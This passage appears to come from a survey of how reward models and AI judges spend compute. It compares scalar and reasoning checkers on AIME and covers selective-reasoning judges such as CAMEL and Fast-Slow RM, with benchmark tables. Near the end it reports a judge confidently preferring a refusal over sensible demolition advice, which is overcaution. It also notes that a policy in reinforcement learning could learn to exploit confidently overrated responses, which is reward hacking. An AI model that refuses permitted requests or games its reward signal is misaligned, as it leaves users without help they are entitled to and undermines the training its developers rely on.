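On AIME, the scalar checker did worse than a simple vote when used alone, but combining the two did better than the vote alone. Scoring 32 solutions with the scalar checker added 2 per cent to the computing used to write them, while one written check of each solution added more than 150 per cent.

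The scalar method did better on AIME at budgets below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations per problem, or 22.5 minutes on one H100 processor. Above that, Heimdall did better if it checked each solution twice. At the crossover, by the paper's compute figures, the budget covers about 34 solutions with scalar scores or about nine with two written checks each. Extra solutions help more than better checking until they stop adding correct answers, because no checker can pick a correct answer that the model never wrote.

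The scalar method's largest reported lead, 15.3 points at 13.8 minutes, is weak evidence for it. Writing one solution and checking it twice takes all 13.8 minutes, so Heimdall apparently had only one solution to choose from. At 15.7 minutes, enough for four solutions, the lead was 2.8 points.

The two checkers also differ in size. Heimdall, the reasoning model, needed 76 times as much arithmetic per check as the scalar model, but it also has about 21 times as many parameters, so writing out the reasoning accounts for a factor of roughly 3.6. A scalar checker with 32 billion parameters might have moved the crossover in either direction.

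These results concern problems with checkable answers. The labels recorded whether a solution was correct, and the vote worked because different solutions could end in the same number. This kind of vote can't be used on a task such as writing a letter of condolence, because eight letters would have no common answer to count. Without the vote, the scalar checker would have lost much of its advantage.

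How a judge uses its computation also affects its score. *ReflectRM* (2026) compares two judges that each generate 15 pieces of text per pair. One took a majority vote over 15 judgements and averaged 73.6 per cent over four benchmarks. The other wrote eight judgements, then made seven comparisons between them, and averaged 76.4 per cent.

### Reasoning only about uncertain pairs

A developer can also save computing by having the judge reason about only some pairs. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models as prompted judges with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and code. On safety and factual knowledge, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy, in some cases because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations.

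Zhang and colleagues then trained a small network to decide from the text of each pair whether to switch reasoning on. On familiar data, it matched the accuracy of constant reasoning with about half the computation. Such a network can do worse on unfamiliar data, because both the benefit of reasoning and the computation it requires change. Reasoned verdicts used 3.4 times as many tokens as direct ones on one training set and 4.7 times as many on the test set, so a network tuned to the first could use too much computation on the second. To reduce this risk, they gave extra weight in training to examples with wrong verdicts and high computation.

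Two other systems use the judge's own confidence. *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has a 14-billion-parameter judge name a winner, A or B, immediately. That verdict stands if |ln(P(A) / P(B))| is at least 5, which means the judge gives its choice a probability of at least 99.3 per cent. Otherwise the judge writes out a comparison and decides again. In training, the judge saw every pair twice, once with A as the forced first verdict and once with B, so that it would learn to correct a wrong first verdict.

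In one case, two responses explained F-centres, which are crystal defects where an electron fills the gap left by a missing negative ion. The judge first chose, with a probability of about 0.83, a polished response that wrongly used "positive ion" throughout. Because that probability was below the threshold, the judge then compared the responses in writing, found the error and changed its verdict.

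Fast-Slow Thinking RM works similarly but uses two measures of confidence. One is the difference between the probabilities of A and B, and the other reflects how much probability the model gives to irrelevant tokens. It reasons only if both measures indicate low confidence.

| Judge and benchmark | Immediate verdict only | Reasoning when in doubt | Reasoning always | Pairs that received reasoning |
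|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL, RewardBench | 90.5% | 92.4% | 92.8% | 33% |
| CAMEL, RM-Bench | 74.8% | 81.9% | 84.2% | 41% |
| CAMEL, JudgeBench | 65.2% | 69.1% | 71.6% | 66% |
| Fast-Slow 8B, RewardBench | 87.5% | 92.0% | 91.9% | 54% |
| Fast-Slow 8B, RM-Bench | 80.3% | 87.9% | 88.2% | 64% |
| Fast-Slow 8B, JudgeBench | 65.1% | 73.0% | 72.4% | 92% |

Selective reasoning raised CAMEL's average score from 76.8 to 81.1 per cent, while constant reasoning raised it to 82.9. In a separate analysis at the same threshold, which also supplied the shares in the last column, CAMEL generated an average of 298 tokens per pair on RewardBench and 505 on RM-Bench. A 32-billion-parameter version of RM-R1 generated about 900 and 1,100. The fast-slow judge averaged 84.3 per cent, compared with 84.2 for constant reasoning, but it used only 22.5 per cent fewer tokens and 27.1 per cent less time. Nearly all the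 savings came from the easier benchmarks.

Another result in *CAMEL* suggests that better training could have improved the immediate verdicts. Zhu and colleagues used GRPO to train a version of the judge that gives only a verdict. It averaged 79.2 per cent and scored 83.5 on RM-Bench, almost as high as the full judge when it always wrote out its reasoning. Adding written reasoning at test time raised its RM-Bench score by only half a point, but raised its JudgeBench score from 62.9 to 74.2. Better training of the immediate verdict therefore removed most of the need for written reasoning on RM-Bench, but did not reduce it on JudgeBench.

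### What the easy pairs imply

Wu and colleagues ran their 8-billion-parameter judge on all 14,632 test pairs, both with and without written reasoning. The immediate verdict was right on 82.5 per cent of pairs. Reasoning corrected a wrong verdict on 12.3 per cent of pairs and made a right verdict wrong on 5.9 per cent. The system nevertheless sent 61 per cent of pairs for reasoning, and the immediate verdict was already right on about three-quarters of those.

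The immediate verdicts came from a pretrained network that had learned from bare labels with a Bradley-Terry-style loss. It was right on 82.5 per cent of pairs, though some of those verdicts were lucky guesses. If it knew the answer to some pairs and guessed the rest at even odds, it would have to know about 65 per cent to reach that score. This supports the defenders of pairwise labels for a majority of pairs, where pretraining and the labels were enough and written reasons added nothing to the verdict. The judge also read both responses together, so a scalar model, which scores each response separately, might find fewer of the pairs easy.

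The share of easy pairs also depends on the training labels. Skywork-V2, a scalar model built on the same Qwen3 8B base as the fast-slow judge, averaged 83.2 per cent on these benchmarks without writing any reasoning. The fast-slow judge scored 77.6 with immediate verdicts and 84.3 with selective reasoning, but it learned from 20,000 pairs, while Skywork-V2 learned from 26 million that language models had helped to curate. The Skywork developers therefore used a great deal of machine reasoning once, when they labelled the data, rather than at every verdict.

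Confidence predicts accuracy less well on hard material. On JudgeBench, 22.9 per cent of the verdicts that CAMEL accepted without reasoning were wrong. When a user asked how best to destroy an old building on their own land, CAMEL confidently preferred a refusal over sensible advice about permits and asbestos. It still preferred the refusal when the researchers made it reason.

Such errors could matter more in reinforcement learning, because a policy could learn to produce responses that the judge confidently overrates, and these would never trigger the written check. In the Meta and Yale experiments, judges that reasoned at greater length also produced better policies, so skipping reasoning to save tokens may harm training more than the ranking scores suggest.
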